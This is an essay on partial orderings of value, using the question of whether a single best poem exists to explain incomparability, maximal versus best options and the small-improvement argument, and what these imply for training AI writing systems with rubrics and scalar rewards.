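# Whether creative work can have a single best: partial orderings of value and the use of optimisation in AI

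## What it would take for one poem to be the best possible

An ordering of things by value is partial when it contains pairs in which neither thing is better and the two are not equally good. Works of art are a familiar example. A reader may be sure that a great sonnet and a great epic are both better than a greeting-card verse, yet be unable to say which of the two is greater. If some of the finest poems stand in that relation to each other, there may be no single best possible poem. Economists and philosophers have worked out the logic of partial orderings for choices of every kind. That logic also matters for AI, because developers train and test systems that write using numerical scores, which rank any two works as better, worse or equal.

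The economist Tyler Cowen and Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, rated poems numerically in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Cowen's podcast *Conversations with Tyler* recorded before an audience that October. Cowen asked how good GPT-6, then unreleased, would be at poetry. He guessed that within a year OpenAI would have a model able to match the median poem by Pablo Neruda, the Chilean Nobel laureate, but not Neruda's best. Altman expected much the same, something like a real poet's okay poem. They disagreed about the top of the scale. Cowen saw a big gap between a Neruda poem that is a 7 out of 10 and one that is a 10. He thought models would reach 8.8 within a few years but was not sure they would ever reach 10. Altman replied, "I think we will reach the 10, and you won't care," because people care a great deal about who made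 a work of art. At a live taping of another podcast, Wisdom of Crowds, Cowen went further than his earlier guess and said that models already write poems as good as the median Neruda.

Cowen doubted the 10 because a poem that good may have a quality that no rubric contains. Developers often evaluate models with rubrics, lists of criteria against which a grader marks each output, and training on them might lead models away from such poems. Altman answered that people who cannot write a 10 may still be able to recognise one, and that this might be all the developers need. Cowen said that perhaps only humanity as a whole decides which poems are 10s, by a process that is "a little mysterious and history-laden". Altman agreed that the verdicts change from one generation to the next, but he thought that the process, whatever it is, could give an AI some sort of signal.

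### What a score out of ten presupposes

The two men disagreed about how high a model's poems can score, but both took the scale for granted. A reader commenting on the exchange at The Common Reader, a literary site, asked what it means to call a poem a 10, a 9 or a 7. The reader also asked whether the score, if it combines a poem's place in tradition, the approval of critics and the enjoyment of ordinary readers, is a median of the three or gives one of them more weight.

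If every poem has a mark out of ten, then for any two poems, either one is better or they are equally good. An ordering with this property is called complete. Cowen's remark about the gap between 7 and 10 also assumes that distances on the scale have meaning. A ranking alone records only order, so relabelling 8.8 as 7.1 would not change the ranking if the poems stayed in the same sequence. The scale stops at 10, but that does not imply a single best poem. Cowen and Altman speak of "a 10" as one speaks of a grade, which any number of poems could earn.

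They also didn't say in what respect a poem would be a 10. Altman's reply separates technical merit from what people care about, and a poem might do well on one and badly on the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the respect in which someone compares two things the covering consideration. For now, the covering consideration will be poetic merit, whatever that comes to.

Altman did not say what form the signal to an AI would take. In practice it is often a scalar reward, a single number for each output that the model is trained to increase. The number commonly comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. Scoring outputs this way relies on the same assumptions as the mark out of ten.

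For written texts, having marks is equivalent to having a complete ordering. Marks produce a complete ordering, as above. Conversely, someone with a complete ordering of all texts could go through them one at a time, shortest first, and give each the same number as any text it ties with, or else a number higher than every text below it and lower than every text above it among those already numbered. This is always possible because there is another number between any two. So if every pair of poems has a ranking, a single score can record it, even if poetry is not the sort of thing one measures in numbers. A single score is a problem only if some pair has no ranking, because any numbers would rank it anyway.

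### Better, equally good, unranked

The basic notion is the relation "at least as good as". It is a partial ordering if every work is at least as good as itself and the relation is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Everything else follows from that one relation:

- X is better than Y if X is at least as good as Y but the reverse does not hold.
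- X and Y are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.
- X and Y are unranked if neither is at least as good as the other.

A complete ordering is then a partial ordering with no unranked pairs.

Mathematicians use "partial order" in a stricter sense, in which two different items can't each be at least as good as the other, so they never tie. Whole numbers ordered by size meet this condition, but two different poems might be equally good. The exact term for a transitive relation that allows both ties and unranked pairs is "preorder". The literature on value mostly uses "partial ordering" anyway, which is harmless as long as ties remain possible.

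For example, suppose that poems have only two merits, music and insight, each marked out of ten, and that one poem is better than another if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

| Poem | Music | Insight | Which of the others it is better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | none |
| A+ | 9 | 2 | A |
| B | 4 | 4 | D |
| C | 1 | 9 | none |
| D | 3 | 3 | none |

Before we add A+, the only ranked pair among the four poems is B and D. B is better because it scores 4 for both music and insight, while D scores 3 for both. A has much more music than B but less insight, and C has much more insight than B but less music. Even D, which looks the weakest, is unranked against A because it has three points of insight to A's one.

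A best item (mathematicians say "greatest") is at least as good as every other item in the set. An item is maximal if no other item in the set is better. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) discusses this distinction in *Reason and Justice*, where he writes "optimal" for "best". He cites a classic treatment by Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of French mathematicians, and complains that writers on ethics often overlook the distinction. Every best item is maximal, but a maximal item may not be best if some pairs are unranked. Among A to D, the poems A, B and C are maximal because nothing in the set is better than any of them, but none of the three is best because none is at least as good as the other two. D is not maximal, because B is better. When scores on several dimensions fix the ordering, as here, a maximal item is also called "undominated" or "Pareto optimal".

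A+ replaces A in the maximal set and, like A, is unranked against B, C and D. The small-improvement argument, which philosophers use to show that some real pairs are unranked, builds on cases like this, where A+ is better than A but still not better than C. The five poems cannot show that real pairs are unranked, because the rule used to compare them already implies that some pairs will be. The rule also ranks one poem above another only when anyone who accepts the marks must agree. It would therefore leave A unranked against a poem with 8 for music and 8 for insight, even though nearly every reader would prefer the second.

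One way to rank every pair is scalarisation, which combines the scores on several dimensions into one number. With equal weights, A and C tie at 5. With 60 per cent of the weight on music, A leads by 5.8 to 4.2, and with 60 per cent on insight, C leads by the same margin. Each weighting agrees with the cautious rule wherever that rule ranks a pair, and also compares the pairs that the rule leaves unranked. The reader at The Common Reader was therefore right to ask about weights, because the ranking of A and C depends on them.

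### Ties, unranked rivals and endless improvement

"The best possible poem" names exactly one work only if there is a best poem and no other poem is equally good. This condition can fail in three ways.

The mildest way for there to be no single best poem is a tie at the top. If two different poems both scored 10 for music and 10 for insight, each would be at least as good as every possible poem, so both would be best. Anyone who wanted the best could choose either and lose nothing.

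Choosing any one of A, B and C means giving up something that another offers. A reader who chooses A over C gains eight points of music but loses eight of insight, and no rule establishes that this exchange is fair. There are therefore several maximal poems, unranked against each other, and no best one.

A set of poems can have a single best even if some of the poems in it are unranked against each other. Suppose we add a poem with 9 for each merit to the set. It is better than A, B, C and D, so it is the single best of the five, although A, B and C are still unranked against each other. If a set has a best item, any other maximal item must tie with it. An argument that there is no best possible poem therefore needs a further premise, that no possible poem combines the merits of the unranked ones well enough to beat them all. That premise concerns what language can do. It would hold if, past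 a certain point, gaining more of one merit means losing some of another, as seems to happen with compression and clarity.

The remaining way for there to be no best poem is for every poem to have a better one, in which case no poem is even maximal. This can happen even if quality has an upper limit. Suppose the nth revision of a poem scored 10 − 1/n, so that the first three scored 9, 9.5 and about 9.67. Every revision would be followed by a better one, but none would reach 10.

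Whether poems can keep improving forever depends first on whether the number of possible poems is finite. It is finite if a poem can have at most 600 characters, about the length of a sonnet, and uses only 30 symbols (the alphabet, the space, the line break and two punctuation marks). Each character can be any of the 30 symbols, so there are 30^600 texts of exactly 600 characters. Shorter texts add about 3 per cent, for a total of about 10^886.

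The number of texts of sonnet length is finite, so if "better" is transitive between poems, at least one of these texts is maximal, meaning that no other is better. This holds whatever poetic merit turns out to be, and even if the ordering is partial. Suppose we start from any text and keep moving to a better one whenever there is one. We can never return to an earlier text, because by transitivity it would then be better than itself. Since there are finitely many texts, we must eventually stop, and we can stop only at a maximal one. This search is impossible in practice, because there are far more texts than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A best text of that length need not exist, though it would if the ordering were complete, since every maximal item in a complete ordering is a best one. For short poems, then, there is a best unless some of the maximal poems are unranked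 against each other.

If poems can be any length, the set of texts is infinite and the argument no longer holds. An epic that always improved with one more good canto would have no maximal version. But poems might only get worse beyond a certain length, in which case a maximal poem would still exist. Human lifespans set a limit anyway, since a text too long for anyone to finish in a lifetime is hardly a candidate for the best poem. Endless improvement is a smaller obstacle to there being a single best poem than the existence of poems that can't be ranked against each other.

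The argument so far assumes that a poem is just its text. On Altman's view of what people care about, the same words might be worth more from a person than from a machine, and we would then have to rank pairs of text and author. If there are finitely many authors, the set of pairs is still finite, so the argument still holds.

### How dimensions multiply the maximal works

Critics might name a dozen merits, and each one added makes it harder for one work to be at least as good as another on all of them. If scores are drawn at random, each independent of the others, a work has a one in four chance of beating another on both of two merits and the same chance of losing on both, so half of all pairs are unranked. The unranked share rises to three-quarters with three merits and 99.8 per cent with ten.

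Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), in *On the distribution of the number of admissible points in a vector random sample*, worked out how many undominated works to expect. For two dimensions, the number can be found by lining up the 1,000 works by music, highest first. A work is undominated exactly if it sets a new record for insight, meaning that its insight exceeds that of every work ahead of it in the line. The highest insight among the first k works is equally likely to be at any of the k places, so the kth work sets a record with a chance of 1/k. The expected number of undominated works is the sum of these chances, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000, which is about 7.5. Baryshnikov, in *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes*, describes the same link with record-setting.

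The same argument extends to three dimensions. If the works are ordered from highest to lowest on the first score, the kth work is undominated when none of the k − 1 works ahead of it dominates it on the other two. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of the first k works are undominated on those two scores. Each of the k works is equally likely to be among them, so the kth work's chance of being undominated is that sum divided by k. Adding these chances for all 1,000 works gives an average of 28.8 undominated works. The same step can be repeated for each further dimension.

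| Dimensions | Share of pairs unranked | Expected number of undominated works out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 28.8 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 76 |
| 5 | 93.8% | 157 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 765 |
| 20 | over 99.99% | more than 999 |

According to Bai, Devroye and colleagues (2005), in *Maxima in Hypercubes*, the expected number of undominated works among a large number n grows like (log n)^(d−1)/(d−1)!, where d is the number of dimensions and log is the natural logarithm. This growth is slow when there are few dimensions, so a million works on two dimensions have only about 14 undominated ones. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, let the number of dimensions rise with n and found a sharp threshold at about 2.885 times log n, or about 20 dimensions for 1,000 works. With clearly fewer dimensions, the number of dominated works grows without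 limit as n does, while with clearly more, the chance that any work dominates another approaches zero. How the scores are spread does not matter, as long as exact ties have zero probability, because only the order of the works on each dimension counts.

On one reading, Cowen's worry about rubrics is that a poem may look poor because the rubric, which is a list of dimensions, omits what the poem does well. If we also score the five poems on a third merit, strangeness, and D gets 10 and B gets 2, then B is no longer better than D, and D joins the maximal poems. Adding a dimension can make a dominated work undominated, but it can make an undominated work dominated only by breaking an exact tie.

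Independence is a strong assumption, and it surely doesn't hold for the scores of real poems. If a gifted poet tends to be good at everything, the scores rise and fall together and fewer works are undominated. If every dimension ranks the works in the same order, only one is. If works that are strong in one merit tend to be weak in another, more are undominated. Suppose the marks for music and insight each run from 0 to 1 but can't add up to more than 1, and the works are spread evenly over the triangle this allows. The correlation between the marks is then −0.5, and about 55 of 1,000 works are undominated, compared with 7.5 under independence. With three merits whose marks are limited in the same way, the number is about 240, compared with 28.8. According to a formula from Bai and colleagues for this case, the number grows like the square root of n on two dimensions and like n^(2/3) on three,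 far faster than any power of a logarithm. If every gain in music meant an equal loss of insight, all 1,000 works would be undominated.

The cautious rule of comparison matters at least as much as the correlation. Suppose critics agree only that a gain of ten points in either music or insight always makes up for the loss of one point in the other. They can then rank many pairs of poems that were unranked. Baryshnikov's general theorem implies that, for independent scores, the expected number of maximal works then stops growing with n. With this exchange rate, it settles at about three, whether the critics have 1,000 poems to compare or a million. The large numbers in the table result from refusing every trade-off between merits, which few critics do.

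### Choosing without a best

Sen argues that a reasonable choice requires only a maximal option, meaning one that no other option is better than. A person who has to pick a poem may feel stuck if there is no best one, but on Sen's account they are mistaken to think they must keep reasoning until they find an option at least as good as all the others.

In Sen's main example, Ashraf, who is committed to fighting terrorism in West Asia, learns that a terrorist group plans two attacks, only one of which he can prevent. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may conclude neither that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand, nor the reverse. For Sen, this can be the result of reasoning and doesn't show that Ashraf gave up early. Many other comparisons remain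 easy. For example, losing Nineveh is plainly less bad than losing the whole of Syria. If preventing either attack is better than everything else Ashraf could do, he has good reason to prevent one of them and no reason to do anything else.

Sen agrees that a question about value must have an answer, but argues that this doesn't guarantee a ranking. In his example, the first option is not at least as good as the second, and the second is not at least as good as the first. A ranking requires the further assumption that if one option is not better than another, the other is at least as good as it. This assumption is called completeness, and Sen wants a reason for it. He thinks the reply that a complete ranking would help people decide begs the question and ignores that they can decide well enough without one. His argument also doesn't depend on the lack of a common unit of measurement. Someone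 who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them, even though no unit measures both.

This shows that an evaluation can coherently result in a partial ordering, but it does not show that any two poems, or Ashraf's two options, really are unranked. A critic who thinks that more reflection would always settle the matter can accept all of the logic. Sen allows for such cases by calling incompleteness tentative when further facts or thought might remove it, and assertive when it is the settled outcome of reasoning.

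Buridan's ass belongs with the tentative cases. A donkey stands before two haystacks, cannot work out which is better, and starves. Sen finds the usual version, in which the donkey is indifferent between them, uncharitable, because if the stacks were equally good, both would be best, and even a chooser who insisted on the best could eat from either. He supposes instead that one stack probably was larger or more luscious, but the donkey could not tell which. Sen writes that it "died for the cause of 'optimal choice'", when it should have gone to one of the stacks because either was better than starving. The same advice would hold if the stacks had been truly unranked.

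For an editor choosing among poems A to D to fill one page, leaving the page blank is the equivalent of starving. That would be unreasonable, and so would printing D, since B is available and better. Printing A, B or C would be reasonable. Sen says that reasoning alone cannot determine the choice in such cases, and he does not find this regrettable. The editor can also prefer B to D without having a conception of a perfect poem. Sen makes the same point about justice. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for the abolition of slavery, and they could agree on that without agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be like.

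Sen's advice to choose any maximal option helps more when the ordering ranks more of the options. It is sensible and nearly sufficient for choosing between two haystacks, or among three maximal poems out of four. But if an editor scored 1,000 submissions on 20 independent criteria and would not trade any criterion against another, almost every submission would be maximal, and the advice would exclude almost none. The editor would need reasons for some trade-offs, even rough ones like the ten-for-one exchange between music and insight.

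## Best for what purpose

A poem's purpose can often give an editor reasons for trading one merit against another. If schoolchildren are going to learn the poem by heart, music may matter more than insight. In an anthology of philosophical verse, insight may matter more. So far "better" has meant better in poetic merit, which has not been defined, so two judges may disagree about a pair of poems because they are answering different questions.

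Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that every comparison of value relates three things: X is better than Y with respect to V, where V is the covering consideration. Mozart may be better than Michelangelo at chess, at spelling or in creativity, but a person who says only that he is better has left the comparison incomplete. Comparisons that have nothing to do with value also need a respect. Chang points out in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

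V can be a purpose, such as fitness for a wedding, or a quality, such as beauty. Each V has its own "at least as good as" relation, so the best poem for one V may be a poor one for another. Transitivity holds only within a single V. If X is more musical than Y, and Y is more insightful than Z, nothing follows about how X compares with Z.

### Good as a poem

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach had already made a similar claim about the word "good". He distinguished predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "big". "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". If "this is a big flea" split in the same way, a big flea would be a big animal.

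Geach argues that "good" is attributive, meaning that nothing is just good, but only good as a thing of some kind, as a good poem is good as a poem. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by having one report that it is good and the other that it is a car, because nobody can tell whether a thing is good before knowing what sort of thing it is.

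Geach argues that "good" is not ambiguous, even though knives and stomachs have to meet different standards. He compares it to "the square of", which has a single meaning even though there is no one number we can multiply every number by to get its square. Just as every number has a definite square, "good" sets a definite standard when it comes with a noun that has enough content. "Event" has too little. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event.

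The word "poem" implies a more definite standard of goodness than "event" does, but a less definite one than the names of most tools. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, says that a good fountain pen is one that serves the typical purposes of people who want fountain pens. It must be sturdy, not leak, hold enough ink for several pages and have a nib smooth enough not to tear the paper. People want poems for mourning, courtship, worship, jokes and exams, and a poem that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another.

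Thomson agrees with Geach that nothing is just good. St Francis was good and chocolate is good. If they shared a single property of goodness, it should make sense to ask which was better, but it does not. Thomson speaks instead of "goodness in a way", and she allows more ways than Geach's formula suggests. A thing can be good of its kind, good for use in something, such as making cheesecake, or good for a particular person. A fine elegy is good of its kind but bad for use at a wedding. Geach allows for such cases too, since a tennis stroke is a human act but a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act.

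Some philosophers defend the idea that things can be simply good or bad, and not only good or bad as a kind of thing or for some use. For instance, a person can call a nuclear missile bad while admitting that it is an excellent missile. But someone who asks for the best possible poem wants a text that is good as a poem or good for some use, and does not usually mean the text whose existence would be best for the universe.

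Geach concludes that we should expect a good God to create a good world, and he rejects the idea that it would have to be the best of all possible worlds. In the same way, a couple who commission a wedding poem can expect a good poem without supposing that there is exactly one the poet ought to have written.

### Apples and oranges

Apples and oranges can be compared once we name the respect in which we are comparing them. If people who say they can't be compared have no particular respect in mind, their comparison is only incomplete. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on incommensurable values, Chang gives the examples that oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy and that cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift.

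A comparison can also fail because the respect in which two things are compared does not apply. Rotten eggs and the number nine can't be compared for tastiness, because a number isn't the kind of thing that could be tasty. Chang calls the two noncomparable with respect to tastiness. A lamp could be tasty but isn't, so it scores low and can still be compared with an egg. Things that are noncomparable in one respect may be comparable in another. For example, the number nine may well be more pleasant to think about than rotten eggs.

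A shopper can compare apples and oranges in every respect that matters, since both have a taste, a price and a vitamin content. Poems are more likely to be noncomparable, because a criterion that matters for one may not apply to another. Chang says that Michelangelo, who never gave a musical performance, falls outside the range of "success in musical performance". By the same reasoning, an unrhymed poem in free verse falls outside the range of "quality of rhyme". A grader who has to enter a number for every criterion may give the poem a zero for rhyme, so it loses marks for something it never attempted.

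Finally, two items may be unranked even when the respect in which they are compared is clear and applies to both. Someone can know how an apple and an orange taste and judge that neither tastes better, without thinking that they taste equally good. The two may still be comparable, because Chang believes that some unranked pairs are on a par, which is a way of being comparable. Only this kind of failure to rank matters for the argument that there may be no best poem, because it remains after a purpose is named.

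A difference in kind doesn't by itself prevent someone from ranking two options. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) imagines a consumer choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. The consumer's preferences determine whether they favour one bundle, are indifferent, or have no ranking of the two.

The scurvy example is also a weaker answer to the saying than it first appears. Chang warns against calling two things comparable merely because one is better in some respect, since almost any two things would pass that test. Comparing the two fruits' vitamin C doesn't show that they can be ranked by taste.

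Chang treats some puzzles about choice as a sign that the chooser has asked the wrong question. In one case, a person choosing a friend's birthday present wonders whether a handsome copy of *Pride and Prejudice* or an elegant chiffon scarf is intrinsically better. Chang thinks that no covering consideration combines the book's literary merits with the scarf's sartorial ones, and she notes that nobody would call *War and Peace* better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms on those two counts. The giver should instead ask, for example, which present the friend would like.

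She also dismisses even some comparisons that have a covering consideration. She says it is silly and pointless to declare in the abstract that the *Mona Lisa* is more beautiful than Picasso's *Guernica*. A curator deciding which of the two to include in an exhibition, however, has a real reason to compare their beauty.

### What a list of merits leaves open

A request for the best poem is meaningful even if it states no purpose, because "goodness as a poem" is itself a covering consideration. Geach's account supports this, since the noun is supposed to set the standard. This leaves open whether goodness as a poem has enough content to rank the poems.

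Chang argues that a covering consideration can be nothing more than a list. She is replying to a related worry that her view assumes a common measure, when hard comparisons often seem to have no single consideration that combines everything relevant. A person choosing between careers may care about salary, interesting work, congenial colleagues and time for family, and "goodness as a career" can simply be a name for these. In the same way, "goodness as a poem" can be a name for music, insight, strangeness and whatever else a critic thinks relevant.

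This makes covering considerations easy to find, but a list of merits doesn't settle how much each one counts. Critics who agree that music and insight are what matter can still disagree about which of the earlier poems, A or C, is better if they weigh those merits differently.

Chang needs a list to keep the respect constant from one step of an argument to the next, and she does not claim that it will rank everything. She says that a particular career as a janitor might be worse than one as a philosopher with respect to such a list, and that judgement must often draw on more than the list. If the janitor gets home earlier, each career is better in some respect, so to rank the philosopher's career higher, a person has to think that its advantages outweigh the extra time with family.

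Her *Introduction* suggests where such judgements come from. Saving a stranger from severe physical and emotional trauma is better overall than saving yourself a small inconvenience. Chang infers that there must be an unnamed value that includes both morality and self-interest. Lopsided cases like this one fix some of the exchange rates that the list omits. A critic could use them to rank a poem with 8 for music and 8 for insight above A, which scores one point higher for music but seven points lower for insight. They do not help with A and C, where a large gain in one quality comes with a large loss in the other.

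Wang describes a case where both the purpose and the list of outcomes are explicit. Researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States and recorded, for each, total deaths, regional differences in access, the distance organs travelled and how transplants were distributed by severity of illness. One type of policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule ranks every patient, but the list of outcomes does not determine how large the penalty should be. The researchers could eliminate dominated policies, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

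### One poem for two occasions

A more specific purpose can shorten the list or supply weights for the items on it. Suppose three poems get the following marks out of ten for how well each suits a wedding and how well it suits a funeral.

| Poem | Wedding | Funeral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| F | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| M | 6 | 6 | 6 |

M has the highest average, but it is not the best poem for either occasion. Someone who knows the occasion can choose W for the wedding and F for the funeral, and get a 9 instead of a 6.

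For a wedding the order is W, M, F, and for a funeral it is F, M, W. Both orderings are complete, and neither involves a hard comparison. If two critics disagree about W and F because one is imagining a wedding and the other a funeral, their disagreement is no evidence that the poems can't be ranked. Pairs go unranked only if someone judges the poems for both occasions and refuses to weigh one occasion against the other. All three poems are then undominated, meaning that no other poem is better for both occasions.

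The average is the right guide only if the writer must choose one text before learning the occasion, and the two occasions are about equally likely. A poet would meet the first condition if a poem were due today and its purpose would be announced tomorrow. If p is the probability of a wedding, the expected mark is 2 + 7p for W and 9 − 7p for F, while M gets 6 either way. M therefore comes first only if p is between 3/7 and 4/7, or roughly 43 and 57 per cent. Above that range W has the highest expected mark, and below it F does.

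Averaging also requires marks that measure more than order. Suppose the judges of funeral poems gave M a 4 instead of a 6. Their order would still be F, M, W, but M's average would fall to 5, moving it from first place to last. Averaging also assumes that a point gained at a funeral makes up for a point lost at a wedding, which the judges may never have considered. If a badly chosen poem at a funeral would be unforgivable, a 2 may be too high a mark for W there.

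Choosing by occasion needs less information, because it requires knowing only the occasion and which poem ranks first for it, not how far apart the marks are. At even odds, finding out the occasion before choosing raises the expected mark from 6 to 9. If a wedding is 90 per cent likely, W already has an expected mark of 8.3, so finding out adds only 0.7. A poet who receives a vague request should therefore often begin by asking what the occasion is.

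Some events mix the two occasions. At a wedding where the guests also want to remember the bride's late father, the best poem may mention him briefly and then turn to the couple. How well a poem suits that event is a separate mark, which nobody could calculate by averaging the two columns.

### When the prompt names no purpose

The prompt "write the best possible poem" specifies a kind of text but no occasion, reader or use. An evaluator has to supply these to score the result. The evaluator may be a person choosing between two outputs, a developer writing a rubric, or a reward model trained on earlier judgements. If the people judging picture a literary magazine, training will favour poems that suit one. If they have different purposes in mind, pooling their scores may favour a compromise like M.

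Evaluators can also change the purpose without noticing. Chang describes a person choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses. The choice should depend on which would be more enjoyable, but the person can't predict that and decides by novelty instead. Chang calls this a common ploy. It is harmless for an evening out, but a piano competition judge who must rank two contestants by musical talent, and can't, should not give the prize to the one who played the judge's favourite Chopin. Chang adds that deciding this way does not show that the pianists were comparable in talent. A grader who can't tell which of two poems is better may likewise choose by length or rhyme. If the grader records only the winner, nobody can tell from the data that the criterion changed.

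One remedy is to write separate criteria for each request. A grader could then mark a wedding poem on warmth and a funeral poem on consolation, and would choose W and F rather than M. But if the prompt mentions no purpose, whoever writes the criteria has to guess one. A developer who averages the marks across several criteria has also chosen how to weight them, and must justify those weights as well as the criteria.

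A different proposal, from Zhi-Xuan and co-authors (2024), is that developers should align AI systems with the norms of each system's role rather than with human preferences. A system writing for weddings would follow the norms of that job, such as suiting the couple and keeping the guests' attention.

Records of what people chose are a poor substitute for such norms because they do not show why people chose as they did. Wang gives the example of a traveller who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may have preferred Lisbon from the start, picked it arbitrarily because neither city was better, or formed a preference only after long thought, and the record would be the same in each case. Similarly, a record that someone chose W over F does not show whether there was a wedding.

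Wang objects that the norms of a role can leave options unranked. Experts might agree on which values matter in a role, and be certain of them, yet also agree that several ways of weighing those values are permissible. More evidence or discussion would not then produce a ranking, because the experts are already certain and in agreement. Wang exempts a few theories, such as pure utilitarianism, that are supposed to rank everything, but most people who work on AI alignment want to respect a wider range of values than those theories allow. Wang proposes giving an AI agent several reward models with different weights and treating disagreement between them as the sign of a hard choice.

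Wang also expects developers to keep using preference data, partly because it is abundant and partly because the alternatives rely on experts and are therefore less democratic. The concern about democracy seems less pressing for a wedding poem, where the couple can say what they want, than for a policy that affects millions of people.

The objection about unranked options shows that a role cannot guarantee a single best answer, but roles can still be useful for finding good ones. The norms of a wedding reading would exclude F and rank W above M. They might not rank W against a funnier poem that moved the guests less but delighted them more, in which case the couple could reasonably choose either.

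## The argument that some works cannot be ranked against each other

A couple might be unable to say whether a moving poem or a funny one would suit their wedding better because the two are equally good, or because one is better and the couple don't know it. Anyone who claims that the poems are unranked has to rule out both explanations. The small-improvement argument is meant to rule out a tie by considering what would happen if one of the two were slightly better.

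Suppose a critic compares Mozart with Michelangelo and judges that:

1. neither is more creative than the other;
2. a slightly better Mozart, who had also written one more great opera, would be more creative than the actual Mozart;
3. the slightly better Mozart would still not be more creative than Michelangelo.

If Mozart and Michelangelo were equally creative, anyone more creative than Mozart would also be more creative than Michelangelo. The critic denies that the better Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo are not equally creative. Since neither is more creative than the other, they cannot be ranked against each other.

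Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument in 1974 as a puzzle about preferences. Thomas Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* quotes de Sousa's example of a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000. If she really were indifferent, she would also prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. Joseph Raz (1986) restated the argument in terms of what it is rational to judge, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (1988) applied it to the strength of moral requirements. In 2002 Chang called it the strongest existing argument for incomparability, though she draws a different conclusion from it. In her main example, a career in corporate law is neither better nor worse than one in philosophy, and an extra $1,000 in salary does not make the legal career the better of the two.

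### Where transitivity comes in

Suppose again that Mozart and Michelangelo are equally creative, so that each is at least as creative as the other. The better Mozart is at least as creative as the actual one, so by transitivity he is at least as creative as Michelangelo. Michelangelo cannot be at least as creative as the better Mozart, because then, by transitivity, the actual Mozart would also be at least as creative as the better one, who would therefore not be better. So the better Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, which contradicts the critic's judgement.

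The same steps apply to poems scored for music and insight, where A scores 9 and 1, A+ scores 9 and 2, and C scores 1 and 9. If a reader judges that neither A nor C is better than the other, and that A+ is not better than C, then A and C are not tied. The cautious rule of comparison gave the same result only because it allows no trade-offs, whereas this reader is willing to trade music against insight and still finds no ranking.

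No fixed weighting of the two merits could produce these judgements. If w is the weight on music, A scores 1 + 8w, A+ scores 2 + 7w and C scores 9 − 8w. A and C score the same only when w is 1/2, and A+ then beats C by 5.5 to 5. A+ fails to beat C only when w is 7/15 (about 47 per cent) or less, and at any such weight C scores higher than A.

Raleigh objects that the argument can be reversed. Someone who accepts all the reader's judgements, but is sure that every pair can be ranked, will conclude that A and C are equally good and that transitivity fails. Michael Messerli and Kevin Reuter offer a version that seems not to need transitivity, because it only substitutes one equally good item for another. But Raleigh points out that "equally good" does not mean "identical", and that allowing this substitution already implies the part of transitivity that the argument uses.

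The argument therefore depends on having more reason to trust transitivity than completeness. The usual defence of transitivity is that a person with circular preferences could be led to pay for a series of trades and end up with what they had at the start. Critics reply that a person who saw this coming could refuse to trade. Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice, but he thinks the small-improvement argument does nothing to support that intuition. Giving up transitivity would not justify marks out of ten, however. If A and C had the same mark, A+ would need a higher mark than A, which would put it above C.

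### Not knowing which is better

One objection to the small-improvement argument is that being unsure of a ranking does not show that there is none. Donald Regan raised this kind of objection against Raz in 1989, and Christopher Gowans raised it against Sinnott-Armstrong in 1994. A traveller who lifts two suitcases of different shapes may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after she adds a paperback to one of them, but the suitcases can still be ranked by weight. The small-improvement argument is most plausible for things that are very different from each other, which are also the hardest to compare correctly. On Regan's view, a reader of A and C is entitled to say "I don't know which is better", but not "neither is better". If C is in fact slightly better than A+, the three poems have a complete ranking, even though the reader is understandably unsure of it.

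Chang replies that in some cases there is nothing left to find out. In her example, a person tastes a cup of pungent coffee and a cup of fragrant tea, and judges that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. People have special authority about how things taste to them, so it is hard to see how one of the drinks could taste better to this person without their being able to know it. Chang admits that people can miss very faint differences, such as an extra grain of sugar, but the difference between coffee and tea is obvious. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to her that the person might forget the taste of the coffee before trying the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. She answers that the example could instead use two dresses, which a person can see side by side.

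This reply is weaker for poems than for drinks. Readers may have the same authority about which of two poems they enjoy more, but not about which is the better poem, since they sometimes reread a poem and decide that they had misjudged it. Chang accepts that a sceptic could concede the point about coffee and tea and still insist that careers, lives or ways of distributing goods can always be ranked.

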